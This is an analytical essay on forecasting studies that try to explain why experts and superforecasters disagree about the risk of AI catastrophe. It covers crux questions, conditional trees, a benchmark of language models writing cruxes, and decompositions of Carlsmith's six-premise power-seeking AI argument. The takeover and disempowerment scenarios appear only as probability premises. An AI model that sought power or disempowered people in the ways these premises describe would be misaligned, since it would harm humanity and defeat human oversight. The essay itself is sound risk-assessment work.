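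The medians for the METR question give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement comes from P(C) and how much from P(U|C) and P(U|not C). With the skeptics' own 1% chance of a positive finding, their conditional estimates imply

0.01 × 1.00% + 0.99 × 0.10% = 0.11%

With the concerned group's 25% in its place, the result is

0.25 × 1.00% + 0.75 × 0.10% = 0.33%

Nearly all of the gap between the two groups comes from their conditional estimates. If the skeptics accepted the concerned group's probability for the finding, their estimate of catastrophe would triple but stay far below the concerned group's. If they instead kept their own 1% probability for the finding and adopted the concerned group's conditional estimates, their estimate would be 22.8%.

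The same substitution on the other 36 questions never raises the skeptics' estimate above about 0.41%. No single event in the set would raise the median skeptic's estimate enough to close the gap. The largest conditional estimate was 1.3%, for a pair of AI-caused disasters of increasing size.

These calculations combine medians that may come from different people, so the results may not match any participant's views. On the question about lethal technology, the skeptics' three medians imply an estimate of 0.30%, although their median estimate at the start was 0.10%. On the ten-minute version of the METR question, the concerned group's medians were 20% if yes and 12% if no, both below its starting median of 25%, and no single person could coherently hold all three views. Some participants also skipped questions, so the study collected 647 of the 814 sets of forecasts that 22 people could have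 given on 37 questions. Participants' estimates also changed during the study, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes in its public data set, so one person's answers to two cruxes may start from different figures.

Individual forecasts avoid this problem and give the same result. If Blake adopted Yael's probability of a positive finding, Blake's estimate would stay at about 0.2%. Two other skeptics, Kim and Gus, would react far more strongly to such a finding, each rising to 5%. If they adopted the concerned group's 25% probability of the finding, Kim's estimate would rise from 0.02% to about 1.3% and Gus's from 0.5% to about 1.5%. Even if they were certain of the finding, their estimates would be 5%, well below the concerned group's median.

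The probability someone assigns to a crux matters more for how much they expect to learn from it. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' scores using the concerned group's probabilities, the METR question rose from eighth place to second, and its median value of information (VOI) was about 120 times as high.

Locating the gap in the conditional estimates narrows down which beliefs might explain it, but doesn't fully identify them. A person's estimate given a positive finding in 2030 still depends on beliefs about the following 70 years, such as how quickly AI will gain power and how governments will respond. Participants might also converge if several surprising things happened together, but the institute only asked about one event at a time. It couldn't calculate the combined effect by adding up the scores of separate questions, because the events are probably correlated.

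### Peers who change their minds

Among the questions due by 2030, the highest-scoring one for each group was about its own peers. For the skeptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say their estimates had halved.

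Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants mostly treated a change of mind among their peers as a sign of persuasive new evidence, though some may defer to people they respect. Either way, the question covers any news that might persuade someone with a similar outlook, from a disaster to a new theoretical result, so it can score higher than a question about any particular event. Asked about the alignment researchers, Gus wrote, "It would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind". A study of causes needs to find that reason. The peers' views are also estimates of AI catastrophe, so using them to explain a participant's estimate leaves the peers' own estimates unexplained.

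The scores show whose judgement each group trusts. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they wouldn't change their estimates at all. The concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters, but much less than to the researchers. This could mean that trust shapes estimates, or that people come to trust those who already share their conclusions.

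Because of this difference in trust, the question about alignment researchers was the strongest divergent crux. In the middle-ranked pair, Riley's estimate was 30% and Claire's was almost zero. Riley's would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't, while Claire's wouldn't change. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so the expected gap between their estimates grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

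### Expectations beyond 2030

The institute also surveyed the two groups about the longer term. The median probability of "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the skeptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

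The skeptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought some important tasks might still require people and machines might be slow to gain the physical abilities needed to control resources. They also gave a median probability of 20.4% that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's median of 4%.

The 405-year difference between these dates makes speed a plausible source of the disagreement, but nobody measured how much skeptics' low estimates depend on expecting displacement later. None of the 37 crux questions covered what skeptics would estimate if they assumed displacement by 2045.

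The study came closest with its question about growth in world output up to 2070, on which Vincent and Stella drew opposite conclusions. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the groups. Across all 22 participants, the correlation between expecting such growth and the AI catastrophe estimate was 0.72. Yet if the growth came, ten participants would become more worried, four wouldn't change, and eight would become less worried, including six of the 11 concerned participants. A belief that predicts high estimates across people can thus lower the estimates of many who hold it. The correlation is also high partly because the study selected two groups with extreme views.

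Another set of answers suggests more agreement over the very long run. The institute asked about a group of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, or very low human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
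| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups see a substantial risk over a thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, but spread it differently over time. But the two totals may refer to different disasters. The forecasters also gave separate probabilities for each outcome before 2100. The skeptics' medians add up to less than 0.1% for the three kinds of extinction and 6.5% for very low well-being, while the concerned group's add up to 15.5% and 3%. The forecasters didn't give separate probabilities for outcomes after 2100, so the skeptics' later risk may be mostly very low well-being and the concerned group's total mostly extinction.

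### How reliable the answers are

Each group had only 11 people, so a question's rank could depend on who happened to take part. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew 11 people at random from each group, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and ranked the questions again each time.

For the concerned group, the growth question ranked above almost every other question in every bootstrap draw, and the question about alignment researchers did nearly as well. The order below them was less certain. The skeptics' top question, about superforecasters, ranked above each of the others in about 75% of draws, and much of the rest of their ranking was noise. Their sixth question, about AI regulation, ranked above the seventh only about half the time. The bootstrap tests only how the rankings depend on who was in each group. It holds each person's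 answers fixed, so it doesn't measure whether the same person would answer differently on another day.

The three questions that participants answered twice are more revealing about that. The table gives the medians for the ten-minute and one-hour versions.

| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: estimate if yes | Skeptical: chance of yes | Skeptical: estimate if yes |
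|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate on its own | 10 minutes | 40% | 20% | 1% | 0.25% |
| | 1 hour | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.00% |
| AI causes two disasters of increasing size | 10 minutes | 9% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| | 1 hour | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.30% |
| The US adopts several listed AI policies | 10 minutes | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0.10% |
| | 1 hour | 36% | 18% | 50% | 0.10% |

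The question about two disasters described "warning shots", the first killing at least 10,000 people or causing $1 billion of damage, and the second killing 100,000 or causing $10 billion. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe given these events was 37%, higher than its starting median. After an hour it was 17%, lower than the starting median, so the group's estimates now treated the disasters as reassuring rather than alarming. Individual answers to the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%.

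More thought may not be the only reason for the change, because the institute also added clarifications to the one-hour version. These excluded harm that could have happened without advanced AI and losses that were only falls in share prices. But the events that remained were more serious, which would seem to be a reason for a higher estimate. The VOI scores don't show the reversal because they ignore direction. The median share of the maximum was 0.18% for the short version and 0.22% for the long one.

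The answers to the policy question are just as troubling. The short version required the US to be implementing four of 12 proposals by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and the long version required five. Although the long version was stricter, the skeptics' median probability rose from 15% on the short version to 50% on the long one, while the concerned group's fell from 65% to 36%. The short version suggests that the concerned group expected much more regulation than the skeptics did, and the long version suggests the opposite. News during the study and differences in who answered may account for some of this.

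The check for contradictions looks reassuring by comparison. The institute dropped 13 sets of forecasts, four of which were answers to the superforecaster question, the skeptics' best crux. Very low estimates make contradictions easy to produce on that question. The institute dropped no more than two sets for any other question.

Even consistent forecasts may poorly predict how people will react. The concerned group generally expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, but three members lowered theirs during the study, citing the political response to AI. Most of the questions resolve by 2030. If the institute then asks the same 22 people for new estimates, it can compare those with the conditional forecasts from 2023.

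## Interviews that build trees of conditional questions

The organisers of the 2023 collaboration asked about one event at a time. In another project, from May 2022 to October 2023, staff at the same institute asked people to describe sequences of events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked which plausible event would most change the person's AI catastrophe estimate, and then which later event would matter most if the first had already happened. McCaslin and colleagues call the resulting diagram a conditional tree. Each node is an event, and each branch ends in the person's probability, given the events along it, that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

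### From an interview to a forecasting question

The interviewer first asked for the expert's current estimate. The expert then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise the estimate a lot. They picked the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this with the interviewer for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. On average, an event multiplied the expert's estimate by 1.89.

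Beyond the 10% minimum, the interviewers did not ask how likely each event was, which McCaslin and colleagues regret. Without those probabilities, nobody can calculate a value of information (VOI) for the interviewees' own trees.

Staff turned the answers into 75 questions, but their published list marks about 15 as not completed. One expert's branch shows how the wording changed.

| Date | Event the expert proposed | What the written question requires |
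|---|---|---|
| 2030 | AI locks many people out of some important administrative system, and the response is inadequate | Any one of five events, such as AI systems cutting 1% of a country's people off from their money for a year |
| 2050 | Powerful AI systems control much of the physical world, with lethal results, and the response is inadequate | AI kills more than a million people within a year without anyone in charge intending it, and experts judge that the response has barely reduced the risk of a repeat |
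| 2070 | Aligned AGI does not exist | No AI system passes tests of general knowledge, programming and alignment and also has the confidence of safety researchers |

The 2030 question, as staff wrote it, leaves out the expert's condition that the response to the warning be inadequate. Will Aldred, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, objected that such a warning might reduce the risk by frightening people into action. His objection applies to the written question, but the expert's condition had already ruled out that possibility.

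Superforecasters rated the 2070 question without the context it had in the expert's tree. In the expert's branch, it comes after powerful AI has killed many people, so the absence of aligned AGI suggests that the existing AGI is unaligned. On its own, the question also resolves yes if nobody has built AGI. A yes lowered their estimates by a fifth on average, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were thinking of this more reassuring possibility.

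### The comparison with popular questions

Eight superforecasters, all of whom had taken part in the 2023 collaboration as skeptics, first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions to find the most promising ones. They later spent about 20 minutes each on 13 of the interview questions and on ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. One of the eight skipped the follow-up survey, which contained eight of the platform questions and two from the interviews.

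Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. The two best scored 6.34% and 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platform (p = .025, so a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 40 times if there were no real difference). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

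The platform questions were a weak comparison because, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, platforms don't try to find questions that would change people's views on something else. One was about whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess, and another was about whether AI could generate a full-length film. Staff had also picked most of the 13 interview questions because they did well in the quick round, but picked the platform questions for popularity. As a check, they included two interview questions drawn at random from those that had done badly, which scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best platform questions. Interviews can therefore produce some questions that are much more informative than popular ones, but a typical interview question may not be.

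The score of 3.55% for the question about AI locking people out comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scores 25% of the maximum, while the other seven people's answers average about 0.5%. Three of the seven wouldn't change their estimates, and one would become less worried. The top score of 6.34% also depends on a single strong opinion. The comparison between interview and platform questions is more reliable than the ranking of individual questions, because even without the lock-out question, the interview questions due by 2030 are about seven times as informative as the platform ones, based on the published averages. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in the main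 survey.

The ratings were also unstable. For questions due by 2030, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute scores was 0.03. In the one-minute round, all of them scored a question about whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years at zero, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the 20-minute round. For questions due after 2030, the correlation was 0.99, probably mostly because of a few very large scores, since the correlation was only 0.1 to 0.4 among questions that scored below 1%. Two months passed between the rounds, and staff reworded a few questions, so some of the changes may reflect more than noise.

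### What experts and superforecasters found informative

Eleven experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, rated the questions too. The table gives each group's average share of the maximum.

| Event | Due | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems lock many people out of money, voting or other services | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
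| Developers shut down an AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts expect extinction-level pathogens to become feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI outscores graduate students in a broad exam (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
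| AI buys goods on its own on a large scale | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Questions about concrete harm were the most informative for the superforecasters, while the experts' two most informative questions were about alignment. In the interviews, 15 of the 21 experts had named signs related to alignment. The experts also expected to learn much more from the questions for 2040 to 2070 (5.9% on average) than from those for 2030 (0.63%). That difference was significant (p = .043) and held when any one question or person was removed.

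The nine-to-one result comes only from superforecasters. The experts' ratings are less favorable to the interviews. Among the 13 questions the experts rated, the platform's question about the exam came third.

Each expert answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so every average in the last column comes from four to six people. Two questions may differ in score because different people rated them. The contrast over aligned AGI may also be partly due to the question's wording. A yes answer would raise the experts' estimates by half on average, perhaps because they took AGI for granted and the superforecasters didn't.

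Even a reliable contrast would be hard to explain, because the two groups differed in both their estimates and their professions. The experts' average estimate was 16.8%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%. The groups in the 2023 collaboration also differed in profession. That study found a similar contrast, but it adds little support because the same eight superforecasters took part in both studies and the experts came from the 2023 study's list of candidates.

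### How two pieces of news combine

A list of scores for separate questions doesn't show how much two answers would be worth together. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) calls signals substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. For example, a low barometer reading and a cloudy sky both suggest rain, so a person who has seen one gains less from the other. Signals are complements if each is worth more alongside the other. Temperature and dew point each predict rain only weakly, but rain is likely when the two are close together. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) includes an extreme case, in which two signals are each worthless alone but valuable as a pair. A bet that two fair coins will land on different sides is an example, because seeing one coin leaves the odds even, while seeing both settles the bet.

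For two cruxes A and B, the scores combine as follows:

VOI(A and B) = VOI(A) + VOI(B once A is known)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is dangerous mainly if it is both able and inclined to seize control. She gives each of these a 50% chance, independently, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 34% if both are true and 2% otherwise, which makes 10% overall. Learning whether AI is able to seize control would move her estimate to 18% if it is and 2% if it isn't, so that question scores 12.4% of the maximum. The question of whether AI is inclined to seize control scores the same. Together the two questions score 28.1%, because the second adds 15.7 percentage points once she knows the answer to the first. If the questions were about two laboratories' reports on the same test, and the reports always agreed, the pair would score only 12.4% because the second report would add no information.

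McCaslin and colleagues asked only the superforecasters about actual combinations of questions. In early 2024, seven of them considered four high-scoring questions together, which covered lock-outs, pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking AI. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The forecasters gave each combination a probability, with the 16 adding up to 100%, and estimated the chance of extinction if it occurred.

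The group's averages imply an overall estimate of 0.94%. If none of the four events happens, the estimate falls to about 0.3%. If cheap extinction-level pathogens and a million deaths both occur, it rises to 6.21%. The group gave those two events a 2.82% chance of both occurring, so cases where they do account for only about a fifth of the overall estimate. If all four events happen, the estimate rises to about 10%, which is 10.7 times the overall estimate.

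Multiplying the effects of the separate questions would give a very different answer. In the earlier survey, the four events, considered separately, raised the superforecasters' estimates by average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23 and 2.4. These multiply to about 1,400, which would raise an estimate of 0.25% far above 100%. A few extreme answers inflate the averages, but multiplying them also assumes that each event's effect is independent of the others.

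Even after all four alarming events, these skeptics' average estimate would be 10%, still below the experts' average of 16.8% with no such events. The combination therefore wouldn't close the gap between the two camps, and neither did any single event in the 2023 collaboration.

The group figures are rough, however. One of the seven people had moved from 1% to 4.2% since the main survey, and that person's estimate alone adds 0.6 percentage points to the group's average. Another had moved from 0.1% to 0.4%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have caused these changes. If the exercise raised the estimates, it helped form the beliefs it was measuring.

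Staff chose the four questions mostly for their individual scores, so they could have missed complements that look unimportant separately. Chen and Waggoner prove that when someone can choose only a limited number of signals, efficient methods can guarantee a set worth at least 63% as much as the best one, provided the signals are substitutes. For complements, no method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value without an unmanageable number of checks. Asking about every combination of answers isn't practical either, since 13 yes-or-no questions would produce 8,192 possible futures.

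Some interviewees dealt with this by combining conditions in a single question. A yes to the one about high AI spending, hard alignment and inattentive politicians would multiply the experts' estimates by 4.2 on average, more than any other question they rated. But the answers don't show which of the three conditions matters, or whether all of them must hold. The experts never took the combinations survey, and the diagram that McCaslin and colleagues publish for them is not a true tree because it puts three separately rated questions side by side.

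### Reuse and automation

The institute has also tried conditional trees on the outcomes of baseball games. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened the ultimate question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasting on Metaculus. They added four pairs of conditional questions, each linking one indicator to extinction. These pairs can show how a larger crowd would change its forecast of extinction if any one of the events happened, but not if two happened together.

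The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues proposed using language models to write or filter the questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether models can write good cruxes, though not about AI catastrophe. For each of 293 questions on the betting site Polymarket, eight models each wrote one crux that was due to resolve within a window of up to 30 days. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with that in the 24 hours after. This measures how far beliefs actually moved, whereas the forecasters in the trees study had to predict their own reactions.

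The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits of information per crux. A randomly chosen moment in the same window averaged 0.007, and the moment with the largest price movement averaged 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. All eight date from spring 2026 or earlier, and more capable models scored higher, so newer ones would probably do better.

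Small differences in wording had large effects here too. After the theft of jewels from the Louvre, one prediction market was about whether any would be returned by the end of the year. A crux about the arrest of a suspect scored 0.135 bits, but one that also required charges scored 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when the price had already moved.

Dai and colleagues note that other news may have moved a price at the same moment. Their method also needs a market active enough to react and a question that resolves soon, and extinction by 2100 meets neither condition. Each model wrote only one crux per question, so the benchmark doesn't test choosing a second event in light of the first, which is how the interviews built trees.

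The experts' answers are also hard to compare, because each expert built a different tree and two experts' branches rarely contain the same events. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's whole structure and filling in one's own probabilities. Two people who used the same structure could see which probabilities they disagreed about.

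## Comparing reviewers step by step along a chain of probabilities

Everyone who uses a fixed chain of steps assigns probabilities to the same claims, unlike the experts with their separate trees. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, built such a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the risk from AI systems that seek power into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. Open Philanthropy then asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities.

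### Six premises and eleven sets of figures

The final question is whether power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The premises concern "APS systems", meaning AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could do with more power. Each premise is conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

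1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070.
2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
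5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The table gives the figures of everyone who assigned a probability to all six, in percent.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 |
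| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
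| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Two other reviewers left a premise blank. Soares preferred a three-step version, and gave the six figures above off the cuff as a check. All the figures date from 2023 or earlier, so they may not match what these people think now. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022, but the report keeps his original six figures, so readers can't tell which of them he would change.

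### Splitting a gap between two people

Kokotajlo's product is about 107 times Garfinkel's. To see where that factor comes from, divide one person's figure by the other's at each premise. The six ratios multiply to the whole gap, so their logarithms add up to its logarithm:

log(P/Q) = log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂) + … + log(p₆/q₆)

Here P and Q are the two products, and p and q are the figures for each premise. A premise's share of the gap is its term divided by the sum.

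| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 30% | 2.57 | 20.2% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 2.5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.00 | 34.4% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.80 | 12.6% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 24.6% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.31 | 5.7% |

The difference in percentage points depends on which reviewer changes his figure. If Garfinkel adopted Kokotajlo's figure for alignment difficulty, his total would rise by 1.6 points, from 0.4% to 2.0%. If Kokotajlo adopted Garfinkel's, his total would fall by 35 points, from 44% to 9%. Both totals would change by a factor of five, so the logarithmic shares don't depend on which reviewer changes his figure or on which premise comes first.

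The split is exact for the products, but Kokotajlo's product of 44% isn't his overall estimate. He put the risk at 65%, partly because he distrusted long chains of probabilities, and none of the six premises accounts for the difference.

The share for timelines is probably too small as well. The first premise does not distinguish between APS systems arriving in 2030, Kokotajlo's median date, and arriving in 2069. Someone who expects them early may also expect less time to solve alignment, and so give a higher figure for the third premise. The split would then attribute an effect of timelines to alignment difficulty. Soares's answers suggest that this happens. When Carlsmith asked how Soares's numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, he replied that humanity's odds would be much better, so a later date would change his estimates for the other premises too.

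### Which premises account for the spread

The same idea extends to the whole group. Variance measures how widely the logarithms of the products are spread, and covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. A premise's share of the spread is

share = Cov(log p, log P) / Var(log P)

The six shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Premise | All eleven people | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
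| Timelines | 1% | 19% |
| Incentives | 9% | 4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 46% | 24% |
| High-impact failures | 7% | 18% |
| Disempowerment | 35% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 10% |

With all reviewers included, alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for about four-fifths of the spread. But most of that comes from Thorstad, who gave them 0.1% and 0.5%. Including him makes the variance more than five times as large. Without him, those two premises still contribute the most, but together they account for less than half of the spread, and timelines and high-impact failures contribute nearly as much.

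Even these shares depend on how the formula treats covariance between premises. Among the ten people other than Thorstad, only 42% of the variance comes from the premises' separate variances. The other 58% comes from covariance, which the formula splits equally between the two premises in each pair. If the formula left covariance out, high-impact failures would rank first, mainly because of the anonymous engineer's 10% estimate.

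The logarithms of the figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment have a correlation of 0.78 across the ten. Each figure already assumes that the earlier premises hold, so this isn't simply one step carrying over into the next. Carlsmith suggested some common causes in his replies to Soares, including a fast take-off in AI abilities and general incompetence in society's response. A reviewer who believes in either has a reason to give high figures at several steps. Neither belief is a premise in the chain, so a split by premise can't name it as the source of the disagreement. (Regression has the same trouble with correlated beliefs.)

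One person's estimates also vary a good deal. Carlsmith says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind. Four of the 12 reviewers gave overall estimates within that range, so some of the differences between reviewers in the middle of the table may be no larger than the variation in his own estimate.

A larger group gives clearer evidence about the superforecasters. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six premises to 21 of them, and their final medians in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith on the first three premises and much lower ones on the last three. On a log scale, disempowerment alone accounts for 65% of the gap between the product of his probabilities and the product of theirs, while the first three premises narrow the gap by 22%. So an expectation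 of slower progress doesn't explain why these superforecasters were less worried. That agrees with the tournament follow-up, in which the superforecasters' median was still well below the experts' on the assumption of AGI by 2070.

The superforecasters' medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%, so the step-by-step breakdown captures only part of their view. Their 40% on the last premise, compared with Carlsmith's 95%, is also partly a judgement about values, since two people could agree on everything AI will do and still disagree about whether a world run by it would be a catastrophe.

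### Do long chains make the answer too low?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares objects to the form of the argument because people like to look reasonably uncertain and so tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Three such steps multiply to 12.5% and six to about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the number of steps produced it.

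The usual example of this "multiple-stage fallacy" comes from the 2016 US presidential race. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave each a 50% chance. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave about 75%. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the subject, 75% requires something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Many people would find such figures overconfident. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that Silver had probably pictured the later stages using his original view of Trump, instead of asking what he would believe after seeing Trump pass the earlier ones.

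One surprising election can't establish a general bias, but the mechanism is plausible, and Carlsmith acknowledges it in his report. It would also affect reviewers unequally. Someone who gives figures near 95% can't be understating them by much, while someone who gives 50% at every step could be. The chain may therefore exaggerate the gap between them, whereas a bias that lowered everyone's product by the same factor would leave the ratios between reviewers unchanged.

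Carlsmith defends the step-by-step method by arguing that some claims require many things to happen. He imagines someone predicting that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Nobody should judge that prediction in one step, and a short argument can hide how many assumptions it makes. He thinks the skill is in choosing steps that match the real uncertainties, and that if a common factor links several steps, it should be its own premise.

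He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak support, because he already knew the six-step answer and was trying to be consistent. Soares's own check is more informative. His three-step version gave 77% and his six-step version gave 69%, so doubling the number of steps made little difference for him, though the bias would affect someone like him least.

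Soares also objects that the result depends on which outcome is made to require every step in the chain. Carlsmith also wrote his argument in positive terms, as a list of ways for humanity to be fine, and got 95%. But any one item on that list is enough for survival, so middling probabilities for each still make survival likely. Soares offers a chain in which survival needs every step: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that handles it competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of disaster. He doesn't endorse these numbers, but they look as modest as Carlsmith's.

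Carlsmith replies that the result depends on whether survival requires all three. If humanity were certain to survive when all three held and had an even chance otherwise, its total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or about 61%. The same reply applies less to his own chain, because nearly any story in which AI takes over includes great damage and a loss of human power, so few disasters would skip those steps. He adds only a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises.

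Either form can bias an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many routes to an event, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and ends up with a total that is far too high. The discussants in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* thought Carlsmith's model leaned towards optimism, but they didn't think switching to a chain for survival would fix this.

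*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts with the ways humanity could survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful, its goals keep it from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all of these safeguards to fail, so the paper also multiplies probabilities along a chain of steps towards disaster. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that the safeguards are related in ways that make disaster more likely than it first appears. For example, if three safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if a single cause defeats them all.

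A model can include the missing routes explicitly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the probability of an existential outcome through a specified catastrophe to the probability of one without it, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington presents an online tree of many threat pathways, where people enter their own probabilities and compare them with other people's. However, an exact split between steps is possible only with a single chain, because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into a share for each part.

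### Components fitted to a known total

The reviewers at least supplied their own figures. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, had only the totals that well-known people have given in public. Their chain uses the probabilities that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over key decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that, if they are aligned at first, it can't correct them when they later prove harmful (p₄). Disaster can come through either kind of failure, so

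p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

They chose sets of components that roughly reproduce each public total. Very different sets can give similar totals, because one equation can't determine four unknowns. The table shows three of their sets. The last three columns split the gap between each set and the set they fitted to the superforecasters' 0.38%, in which p₁ is 20% and the rest are 10%.

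| Person whose total the set roughly matches | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Total | Share: arrival | Share: takeover | Share: faulty goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 24% | 41% | 35% |
| Dario Amodei | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Elon Musk | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 44% | 56% | 0% |

Any of the three sets would roughly fit a person whose total was between 15% and 20%. Depending on which set is used, faulty goals explain about a third of that person's disagreement with the superforecasters or none of it. Growiec and Prettner say that the components are illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people named. They use the scenarios to study economic welfare, not to explain anyone's beliefs.

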